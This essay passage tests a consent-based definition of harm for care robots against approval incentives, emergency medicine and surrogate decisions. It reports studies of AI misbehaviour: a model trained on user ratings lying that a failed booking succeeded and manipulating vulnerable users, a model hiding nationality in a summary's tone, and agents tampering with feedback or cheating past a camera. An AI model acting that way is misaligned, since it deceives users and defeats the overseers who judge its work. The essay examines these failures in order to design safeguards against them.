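Kumar tentatively suggested that the only true solution may be to remove the difference in power, as far as possible, and make decisions jointly. A reader who agreed compared the problem to that of powerful people who can't avoid flatterers, because flatterers can disguise their flattery if it is forbidden.

Other readers objected that some differences in power should stay. Someone responsible for a small child can't hand over that power without abandoning a duty of care. This seems right about the babysitter, who shouldn't let a toddler decide whether to play on the stairs. It is less convincing about a robot, because a designer chooses how much power the robot has. Ruth's robot needs strong arms to lift her, but not a year's record of her moods. Another reader warned that power in one part of life can carry over into another, as when a boss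 has a relationship with an employee. If the robot that cooks for Ruth has no access to her savings, it is harder for anyone to use her dependence on it to get her money.

One objector suggested that the stronger party should build the most accurate model it can of the weaker one. A superintelligent system could give this model power equal to its own and negotiate with it. That might make the bargaining fairer, but agreement from the model, or even from a copy of Ruth's brain, wouldn't be Ruth's agreement. Ruth might also want different things if her mind were vastly more powerful.

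Another reader replied that consent should not be required in every case. Requiring it assumes that each person is the best available judge of her own welfare, which the reader argued might not be true if a far more intelligent system had her interests at heart. Such a system should let her make the choices she can understand, but protect her from dangers too complex for her. This welfare-based account is coherent, but the system would decide which choices Ruth can understand, and she could do little to correct it if it was wrong.

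### Rewarding a system for agreement

Accidental influence can become systematic if designers reward a system for getting consent. Suppose the robot earns a point whenever Ruth agrees to something. It can earn more points by proposing things she likes, as the designers intended, but also by changing how it asks.

Take a request that she accepts 10 per cent of the time. If the robot makes it ten times and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one yes is:

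> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With 22 attempts, the chance that she agrees at least once is 90 per cent. If better wording and timing raise the chance per attempt to 30 per cent, the overall chance is 66 per cent after only three attempts. The proposed act is the same throughout, so it hasn't become any more acceptable.

A person's answers to repeated requests usually aren't independent. If one person in ten always agreed and the other nine always refused, asking ten times would still get a yes from only 10 per cent of people. Asking again produces more agreement only when people's answers vary, perhaps because of mood, distraction or a wish to be left alone. Some people may agree on the tenth request because they have thought it over, but the yes alone doesn't show this. The consent record described earlier should therefore include refusals, since otherwise it could show one yes and omit the nine refusals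 before it.

The wording of approval prompts in software matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that these prompts show users a command but not its effects on their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An agent rewarded for approvals would have an incentive to put its most doubtful actions in such scripts. The options offered also affect what people permit. In *Options, Not Clicks*, users granted permissions with a defined scope in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the comparison system.

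An agent can get unreliable approvals even if no one rewards it for getting them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed the requests, 20.6 per cent approved by default, and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time. The researchers recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Users might approve requests because they are tired, and an agent that learned from those approvals could misjudge what they want.

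Training on approval can also produce much worse behaviour than nagging. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one test, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, where only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to identify those users and encourage them while behaving properly with almost everyone else. The researchers had described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real people like them may be harder to identify.

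Such targeting is easy to miss. An inspector who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of the vulnerable 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

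### Making consent a condition of helping

A designer could require an AI to get consent before acting, instead of having it maximise consent. Abram Demski considered this in *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?* (2019). In value learning, a helpful system works out what people value and then pursues it. Demski imagines a golem that hates every moment of its existence but can't admit this to itself, and believes it wants to live. A value learner that recognised this mistake might kill the golem. A system that respected the golem's autonomy could talk to it about what it wants, but wouldn't try to convince it that it wants to die.

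Demski then imagines buying a robot that works this way. It does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands the consequences. The instruction booklet recommends that she first consent to discuss the meaning of her commands, because otherwise the robot will often do nothing without explaining why. The robot doesn't pry into her private life, even if doing so would help it serve her. But it doesn't need explicit permission for every movement. If it knows that she likes cream in her coffee, it can infer that she expects cream.

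This has two advantages. The owner has to understand what she is asking for, so the robot is less likely to carry out her command in a disastrous way she never imagined. The robot also can't make her easier to satisfy by manipulating her preferences, since this usually involves fooling her. One commenter replied that a system that learned people's values properly would learn to respect autonomy anyway. Demski answered that an explicit requirement is useful in case the learning goes wrong.

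The proposal leaves open how the robot infers consent. To tell whether its owner is informed and consents, the robot has to work out what she believes and what she wants. Demski conceded that this probably raises all the same conceptual difficulties as value learning. The robot also has to decide which consequences she needs to understand. A trip to buy bananas may change which cities future hurricanes destroy, and she can consent to the trip without knowing that. But if the robot walked in just the right way to cause hurricanes that led to an economic collapse, it would need her separate consent to that.

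Kumar's problem also applies to Demski's robot, which infers consent by watching its owner. The owner's behaviour depends partly on what the robot does. If the designers also reward the robot for finishing tasks, a lack of consent keeps it from earning that reward, so it has an incentive to obtain agreement.

### Protecting Ruth's answer

The strictest remedy would forbid the robot to influence Ruth in any way without her permission, but the robot would break that rule by asking for permission. She could set narrower rules on the day it arrives, when it knows almost nothing about her. For example, she might let it ask about medicine only once, at breakfast, in words her doctor wrote. These rules would limit the robot's control over timing and wording even after it knew her well. But the manufacturer could still steer her choice of rules, and the robot could influence her between questions.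 If it kept waking her at night, for instance, she might agree at breakfast to take the sleeping pill.

People may also find such rules hard to write. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared users' own rules with approval of each action and with automated review. In Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of the rules just told the agent to ask, and when it asked, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The prompts described each action without recommending approval, so neutral wording wasn't enough to protect people.

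A nurse, or a separate program that isn't rewarded for a yes, could ask Ruth instead. The robot would no longer control the wording, but it might still decide when to call the nurse and what to tell her. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA* how this could go wrong. They trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and rewarded it according to the decisions of a second, unchanging model. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which affected the second model's decisions. A robot that briefs a nurse could influence her in the same way.

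Four years before the forum post, Kumar had worked on a more technical remedy called decoupled approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with a personal assistant that is trained to maximise its user's satisfaction and may learn to change her preferences so that she gives higher ratings. In ordinary training, the system gets feedback on an action after performing it, by which time the action may have corrupted the feedback. In decoupled approval, the system uses the same policy to pick two actions independently. It performs one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the approval.

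Suppose the robot can either tidy up or flatter Ruth, and currently does each half the time. Her true approval is 1 for tidying and 0 for flattery, but after the robot flatters her, she adds 10 to her next rating.

| Action she rates | Rating in ordinary training | Average rating with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 1 | 6 |
| Flattery | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the robot learns to flatter her. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points arrive half the time whichever action she is rating, so they add 5 to both averages and tidying keeps its lead. In symbols, let δ(*s*, *k*) be her true approval of action *k* in situation *s*, and let *c* be the corruption. The average change to the policy is proportional to:

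> E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)]

Here π(*k* | *s*) is the probability that the policy picks *k*, and ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make *k* more likely. The corruption drops out because it is independent of *k* and these directions average to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where an agent collects apples and can move the blocks whose positions record its feedback. An ordinary agent tampered with its feedback in 78 per cent of episodes. An agent trained on approval of its own actions, one step at a time, did so in 18 per cent, and a decoupled version did so in 6 per cent. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on approval one step at a time, not from decoupling. The approval came from a program that had already learned the task with access to the true rewards, so the test doesn't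 show what happens when a person approves the wrong thing.

The proof assumes that an action corrupts the ratings of all actions equally. Flattery might do that, but persuasion usually doesn't. If the robot praises sleeping pills, for example, it may raise Ruth's approval of that praise alone. Suppose her true approval of the praise is 0, but she rates it 10 just after hearing it, and she always rates tidying 1. If the robot praises the pills half the time, the praise gets an average rating of 5, so training favours it. If the robot praises them less than a tenth of the time, the average is below 1, so training favours tidying. Decoupling may therefore keep this kind of manipulation rare if it starts out rare, but reinforce it once it is common.

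MONA, a later method, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, so an agent gains nothing by winning Ruth over on Monday to get her to agree to a request on Friday. But it can still gain by manipulating the overseer in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear.

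MONA also needs good approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines a test in which an agent can block a camera and then cheat. In the original results, ordinary training produced cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and MONA with ideal approval produced none. Heath tried approval from trained models in much shorter runs. The best of these also showed no cheating, but the agent had learned too little to have had much chance of learning to cheat. It did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with ideal approval.

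A simpler remedy for repeated asking is to make the robot treat a refusal as final. Having one attempt instead of ten cuts its chance of a yes from 65 per cent to 10 per cent. But the robot would then have more reason to wait for the best moment, which might raise the chance again, to 30 per cent. It could also vary the request by offering another brand or a smaller dose. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach, so Ruth should be able to refuse sleeping pills in general. The refusal should bind only the robot, because Ruth may want to raise the subject again herself. The robot could still prompt her to do so by leaving the packet where she will see it.

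### Consenting to a wrong

All these remedies leave the robot some influence over Ruth's answer. One could respond that nobody can validly consent to the acts of something so much more powerful. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa (2024) reject a similar argument about relationships between people. In one of their cases, Taylor, a 20-year-old student, becomes infatuated with her professor, Gregory, who notices and encourages it. They have an affair for a couple of months. Rees and Ichikawa hold that Taylor consents to the affair, but that Gregory still wrongs and seriously harms her.

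Rees and Ichikawa point out that people who want universities to ban such affairs rarely want to prosecute the professors for sexual assault, which suggests that these people don't really believe consent is absent. Taylor is also better placed than outsiders to know whether she consented, though she may not realise until much later that Gregory mistreated her. If she can recognise the wrong only by deciding that she was incapable of consenting, she has to stop seeing herself as a full agent. Rees and Ichikawa call this "agential demotion" and consider it a further harm.

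A critic could reply that Taylor was capable of consenting, but that Gregory's manipulation made her agreement less than voluntary. Rees and Ichikawa ask what more she would have had to do to consent, and find no plausible answer. The critic could answer that the failing was Gregory's, just as a lie can make consent invalid without any failing by the deceived person. That reply seems good if his manipulation was severe, but weaker if he mainly took advantage of an attraction she already felt.

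If Rees and Ichikawa are right, the affair is a counterexample to the bare definition, because Gregory harms Taylor with her valid consent. Ruth's case raises the same difficulty. If the robot's power makes all her consent invalid, she can't even authorise it to make her tea. But if her consent to the sleeping pill is valid, the definition gives no reason to object to how the robot obtained it. A designer therefore needs some rules that apply even when Ruth agrees, much as a university can forbid professors to have affairs with willing students. For example, the robot might have to refuse to help her leave money to its manufacturer, even if she says the idea was hers.

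## Harm by doing nothing, and people who cannot consent

Ruth is eating lunch when a piece of meat blocks her windpipe. The robot sees what is happening and knows how to help, but stays where it is. Under the bare definition, it hasn't harmed her, because the meat changed her body and the robot did nothing. But pushing hard on her abdomen to force the meat out would change her body, so if she can't signal that she agrees, the definition counts the rescue as a harm.

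A defender could count standing still as an act, as Tait's revised First Law does, but standing still changes Ruth only in comparison with what would have happened had the robot helped. By that comparison, the robot also changes her surroundings whenever it doesn't paint her bedroom or play her piano, and she hasn't consented to most of these omissions. To distinguish failing to rescue her from the other omissions, the defender has to say which help she needs or which help the robot owes her, and the definition alone doesn't mention need or obligation.

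### Cancer inside the boundary

Definitions that rely on boundaries have a similar gap. Davidad's proposal for safe AI, the Open Agency Architecture, would keep a very capable system in a box and use only those of its plans that verifiably meet safety criteria, such as not violating people's boundaries. According to an explanation quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he thought the proposal probably couldn't stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's boundary and interfering there would conflict with preserving that boundary. It could work against violence and pandemics, which reach people from outside.

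This sorts diseases by where they start instead of how bad they are. Some viruses cause cancer years after infection, so a system that guarded Ruth's boundary would have a reason to block the virus but none to remove the tumour.

The bare definition does slightly better, because Ruth can ask for the tumour to be removed. But it gives the robot no reason to offer. If the robot noticed a suspicious mole while helping her dress, it could keep quiet for years without harming her under this definition, whereas telling her would be a change to her mind and so require her consent.

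Davidad never meant boundaries to cover everything. He hypothesised that people could identify a set of features of the future and make an existential catastrophe very unlikely by keeping them all near zero. Such a rule succeeds if humanity survives, even if some people still die of cancer. Similarly, few people fault the law against assault for not requiring anyone to treat the sick, because doctors and other laws deal with illness.

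This is a good defence of a minimal rule of conduct but a weaker one of a definition, because the words "only if" imply that nothing else is a harm. The defence also assumes that a designer can add the missing duties without contradicting the rule. But a duty to save people from choking contradicts the rule whenever the person can't agree to the rescue, so the rule needs an exception as well as an additional duty.

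### Stopping what people depend on

A commenter on the same compilation imagined an AI system that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die because they can't support themselves. The commenter argued that the system would have respected everyone's boundaries while doing something evil.

The reply was that a system that broke an agreement to support people would have stolen from them. That works if there was an agreement, but people could come to depend on the system without one, for example if farmers gave up farming because the machines' food was so cheap. An agreement with an end date would also let the system stop on that date, even if many people would starve.

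The choice of baseline matters here too. If the system had done nothing from the start, people would have kept their farms and skills, so they have lost a great deal relative to that baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, which did best in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, stopping maintenance incurs no penalty because it counts as doing nothing. The method also counts delayed effects, so it might have penalised the system earlier, when it took over each farm. But if each farmer agreed to the takeover, that was not harm under the bare definition either, so the definition counts no harm to the farmers at any stage, even though they all starve.

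The defence of a minimal rule fails in this case because the system has removed the other sources of help. A nurse who has sent all the other nurses home can't leave the patients the way a visitor can. A home-care robot that replaces Ruth's human carer should keep feeding her until somebody else can take over, regardless of its contract. A rule can reasonably omit a duty to help only while someone else is able to help and the rule doesn't prevent them.

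### Emergency treatment and the card in the purse

The law usually lets hospital staff treat a patient who arrives unconscious, even though she can't consent. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal explained the reason for this rule and its limit.

In June 1979, Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived at hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash that had killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse, undated and unwitnessed, which identified her as a Jehovah's Witness. It refused blood "under any circumstances" but accepted several substitutes. Dr David Shulman knew about the card but gave her blood when her condition worsened, and he continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered well and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman may well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the appeal court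 agreed.

The court quoted a textbook that gives three requirements for emergency treatment without consent:

- The patient can't decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
- Waiting for consent would put her at risk of death or serious injury.
- A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

Some lawyers call this implied consent. Mr Justice Robins, who wrote the judgment, thought it more accurate to say that necessity allows the doctor to act without consent. If he was right, the definition as it stands implies that doctors harm nearly every unconscious patient they save.

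Shulman couldn't meet the third requirement, because he couldn't assume Malette would agree to something she had refused in writing on her card. He argued that she might have changed her religion, signed under pressure or not understood the risks, and that he had no chance to advise her. The court found no evidence for these doubts. It also held that her instruction still applied without his advice, because she had written it for situations in which advice was impossible.

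The bare definition also condemns the transfusion, but it would have done so even without the card. The law distinguishes a patient who has refused from one who has said nothing, and a designer could do the same. Under that rule, if Ruth faints while choking, the robot may save her unless her consent record contains a refusal that covers the situation. This small change to the definition brings in a judgment about welfare, because Ruth's silence permits only urgent help that a reasonable person would accept, and somebody has to decide what help a reasonable person would consider worth having.

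### Infants and future people

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the order that doctors and families generally follow outside emergencies. If the patient left an advance directive, a written instruction about future treatment, they follow it. If she didn't, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about her preferences, they choose the option with the best outcome for her, which is the best-interests standard.

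An infant has never had settled values, so only the last standard applies. Under the bare definition, every feed and nappy change is a harm unless someone can consent for the baby. Parents would normally do this, but their power has limits. Global Health Rights summarises a Canadian case in which a child received a blood transfusion despite the parents' objections. The parents claimed a constitutional right to choose their child's treatment, and lost. An adult can refuse blood for herself, as Malette did, but parents can't always refuse it for a baby, presumably because the baby's welfare limits what they may decide.

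Future people can't consent either, and nobody knows them well enough to speak for them. Suppose a company buries toxic waste that poisons a child 150 years later. The bare definition can count this as harm if it covers victims who don't yet exist at the time of the act. But it would then also count planting an oak tree that shades the child's garden as harm. Nobody could have asked the child about either act, so only the effects on the child can distinguish them.

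Derek Parfit described a harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A policy of using up natural resources also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive may owe their existence to it. Their world is poorer than it would have been under a different policy, but they would not have been born into that richer world. As with Shiffrin's wrongful life cases, a welfare account that compares outcomes has no alternative life to compare theirs with. The bare definition doesn't count the policy as harming them either, because their world was already poor when they were born, and without the policy they would have had no surroundings at all. A standard that doesn't compare outcomes, such as Shiffrin's or a minimum level of health and safety, can still count serious burdens on them as harm.

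### A contented patient and her earlier instructions

People with advanced dementia once had settled values, which may conflict with what they seem to want now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using a medical student's account of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She turned the pages of her mystery novels at random and painted the same picture again and again, but seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease.

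Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Margo's experiential interests are in enjoying things, such as her painting. Her critical interests are in living a life that is good as a whole by her own standards, which might include not ending it in dementia. Dworkin argued that Margo can no longer make new judgments about her critical interests, so her earlier judgment still stands. If she catches pneumonia, he argued, withholding antibiotics respects her autonomy. He thought it also serves her best interests, because critical interests matter more than experiential ones.

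Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia would be like for them, and that many don't plan their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin supposed. Margo can't revise her directive, as a healthy person could after learning more. She may also have so little connection to the woman who signed the directive that, on some theories of personal identity, they are different people, and nobody may sign away another person's treatment. Dresser concluded that Margo's carers should give priority to her present interests.

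Some evidence supports the worry about outdated directives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. But this wouldn't be a strong reason to ignore the refusal of a woman who had nursed her own mother through dementia and renewed that refusal every year. Dworkin's argument is most convincing in her case, and Dresser's in the case of someone who signed a standard form in a lawyer's office.

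The bare definition leads to Dworkin's conclusion about the antibiotics, but not because of what Margo signed. Withholding them changes nothing, so it wouldn't be a harm even if she had asked for every possible treatment.

Dworkin also considered a directive in which Margo asked doctors to end her life. If she struggled when she saw the needle, few people would accept that the injection didn't harm her, though a strict defender of consent might say so because she no longer had the capacity to withdraw her permission. The compromise suggested for a frightened Ruth, in which signs of unwillingness can stop an act but signs of willingness can't authorise one, gives a better answer because Margo's struggling would stop the injection even though she isn't competent. The compromise doesn't let her cheerful acceptance of an antibiotic override her earlier refusal, so Dworkin and Dresser could still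 disagree about that case.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Substituted judgment works only if somebody can tell what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review from the previous year that combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates independently guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

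Whether 68 per cent is good depends on how much patients differ. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of imagined strokes, in which 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. They were right 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted yes, so random pairing would have produced agreement in:

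> 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

Five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates identified only one of them. Patients with unusual wishes, like Malette, have the most to lose from a wrong guess, and surrogates can be highly accurate on average but still often be wrong about such patients.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule used no information about the individual, yet it did as well as the surrogates on the same scenarios. The table includes this result and three later tests of AI systems.

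| What the test asked | Who or what predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment choices in 16 studies | Surrogates | About 68% |
| Selected life-saving treatments | Surrogates | 78.4% |
| The same treatments | Simple rule | 78.5% |
| Resuscitation, Swiss survey | Machine-learning models | Up to 70.6% |
| Cancer treatment, synthetic patients | GPT-4 | 70.5% |
| Kidney transplants, synthetic patients | GPT-4 | 80.0% |

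The rows cover different questions, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The Swiss test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), is the most informative because it used survey data from 1,811 real people. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes about resuscitation better than their partners did.

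The GPT-4 tests used simulated patients derived from real patients' answers. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments and predicted 20 others. A separate experiment varied the number of examples, and with five, accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, reported 80 per cent accuracy from five earlier choices about kidneys. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may do better. But simulated patients choose according to a statistical model, which may make them easier to predict than frightened people in hospital.

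Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious system, a language model trained further on one patient's emails, records and other data. They had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. She may die without recovering, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed her mind. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found that even the simpler predictors were not in clinical use 18 years after the original proposal.

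Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's data contain statements about the decision, because her family can read them directly, with the date and context that training would remove. If the data contain no such statements, the predictor is unhelpful, because the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while its output appears to express her views. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and presents them word for word. This seems safer when such statements exist, but when they don't, a prediction may still be better than a relative's guess, provided everyone knows it is a prediction.

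### Is a predicted yes consent?

A correct prediction that unconscious Ruth would agree to an operation establishes only hypothetical consent, so it doesn't give the surgeon her permission.

Earp and colleagues can accept this, since they want the predictor to inform human surrogates and don't claim that it produces consent. They argue that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment helps his family respect his autonomy, even if nobody knows his reasons. That seems right, but a prediction can respect someone's values without giving anyone permission. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* reports a related argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney. Two patients might both refuse a transfusion if asked, but the prediction may be almost decisive for one and matter little for the other, depending on how authentically the refusal would express who each patient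 is.

A prediction that someone would consent is evidence about what that person wants, which may or may not be good for them. With a perfect predictor, Shulman would have known that Malette would refuse blood, although nearly every doctor would have said that she needed it.

Welfare comes back in when the evidence is weak. Suppose a predictor gives Ruth a 70 per cent chance of refusing resuscitation, and nobody knows anything else about her wishes. If letting her die against her will would be four times as bad as resuscitating her against it, the expected costs are:

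> Withholding: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
>
> Resuscitating: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

The doctor should resuscitate Ruth, even though she would probably refuse. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the doctor should let her die. The prediction doesn't show how bad each mistake would be for her. Her own values could, if she had expressed them, but otherwise somebody has to judge. Some surrogates prefer to judge welfare from the start. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 experienced surrogates said they wouldn't use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests.

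These cases force a welfare standard back into the definition, but only for some people. The definition doesn't need one for a competent adult who can answer, or for someone like Malette who has already answered clearly. If a patient left no instructions, their known values can provide much of the answer. For infants, future people and unconscious strangers, there is no answer to find, so we have to consider what would be good or bad for them.

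Under this definition, a doctor who saves an unconscious stranger harms them, because the stranger cannot consent to treatment. Adding a separate duty to help, instead of including welfare in the definition, would not change this, and a robot built to avoid harm would have to leave the stranger alone.
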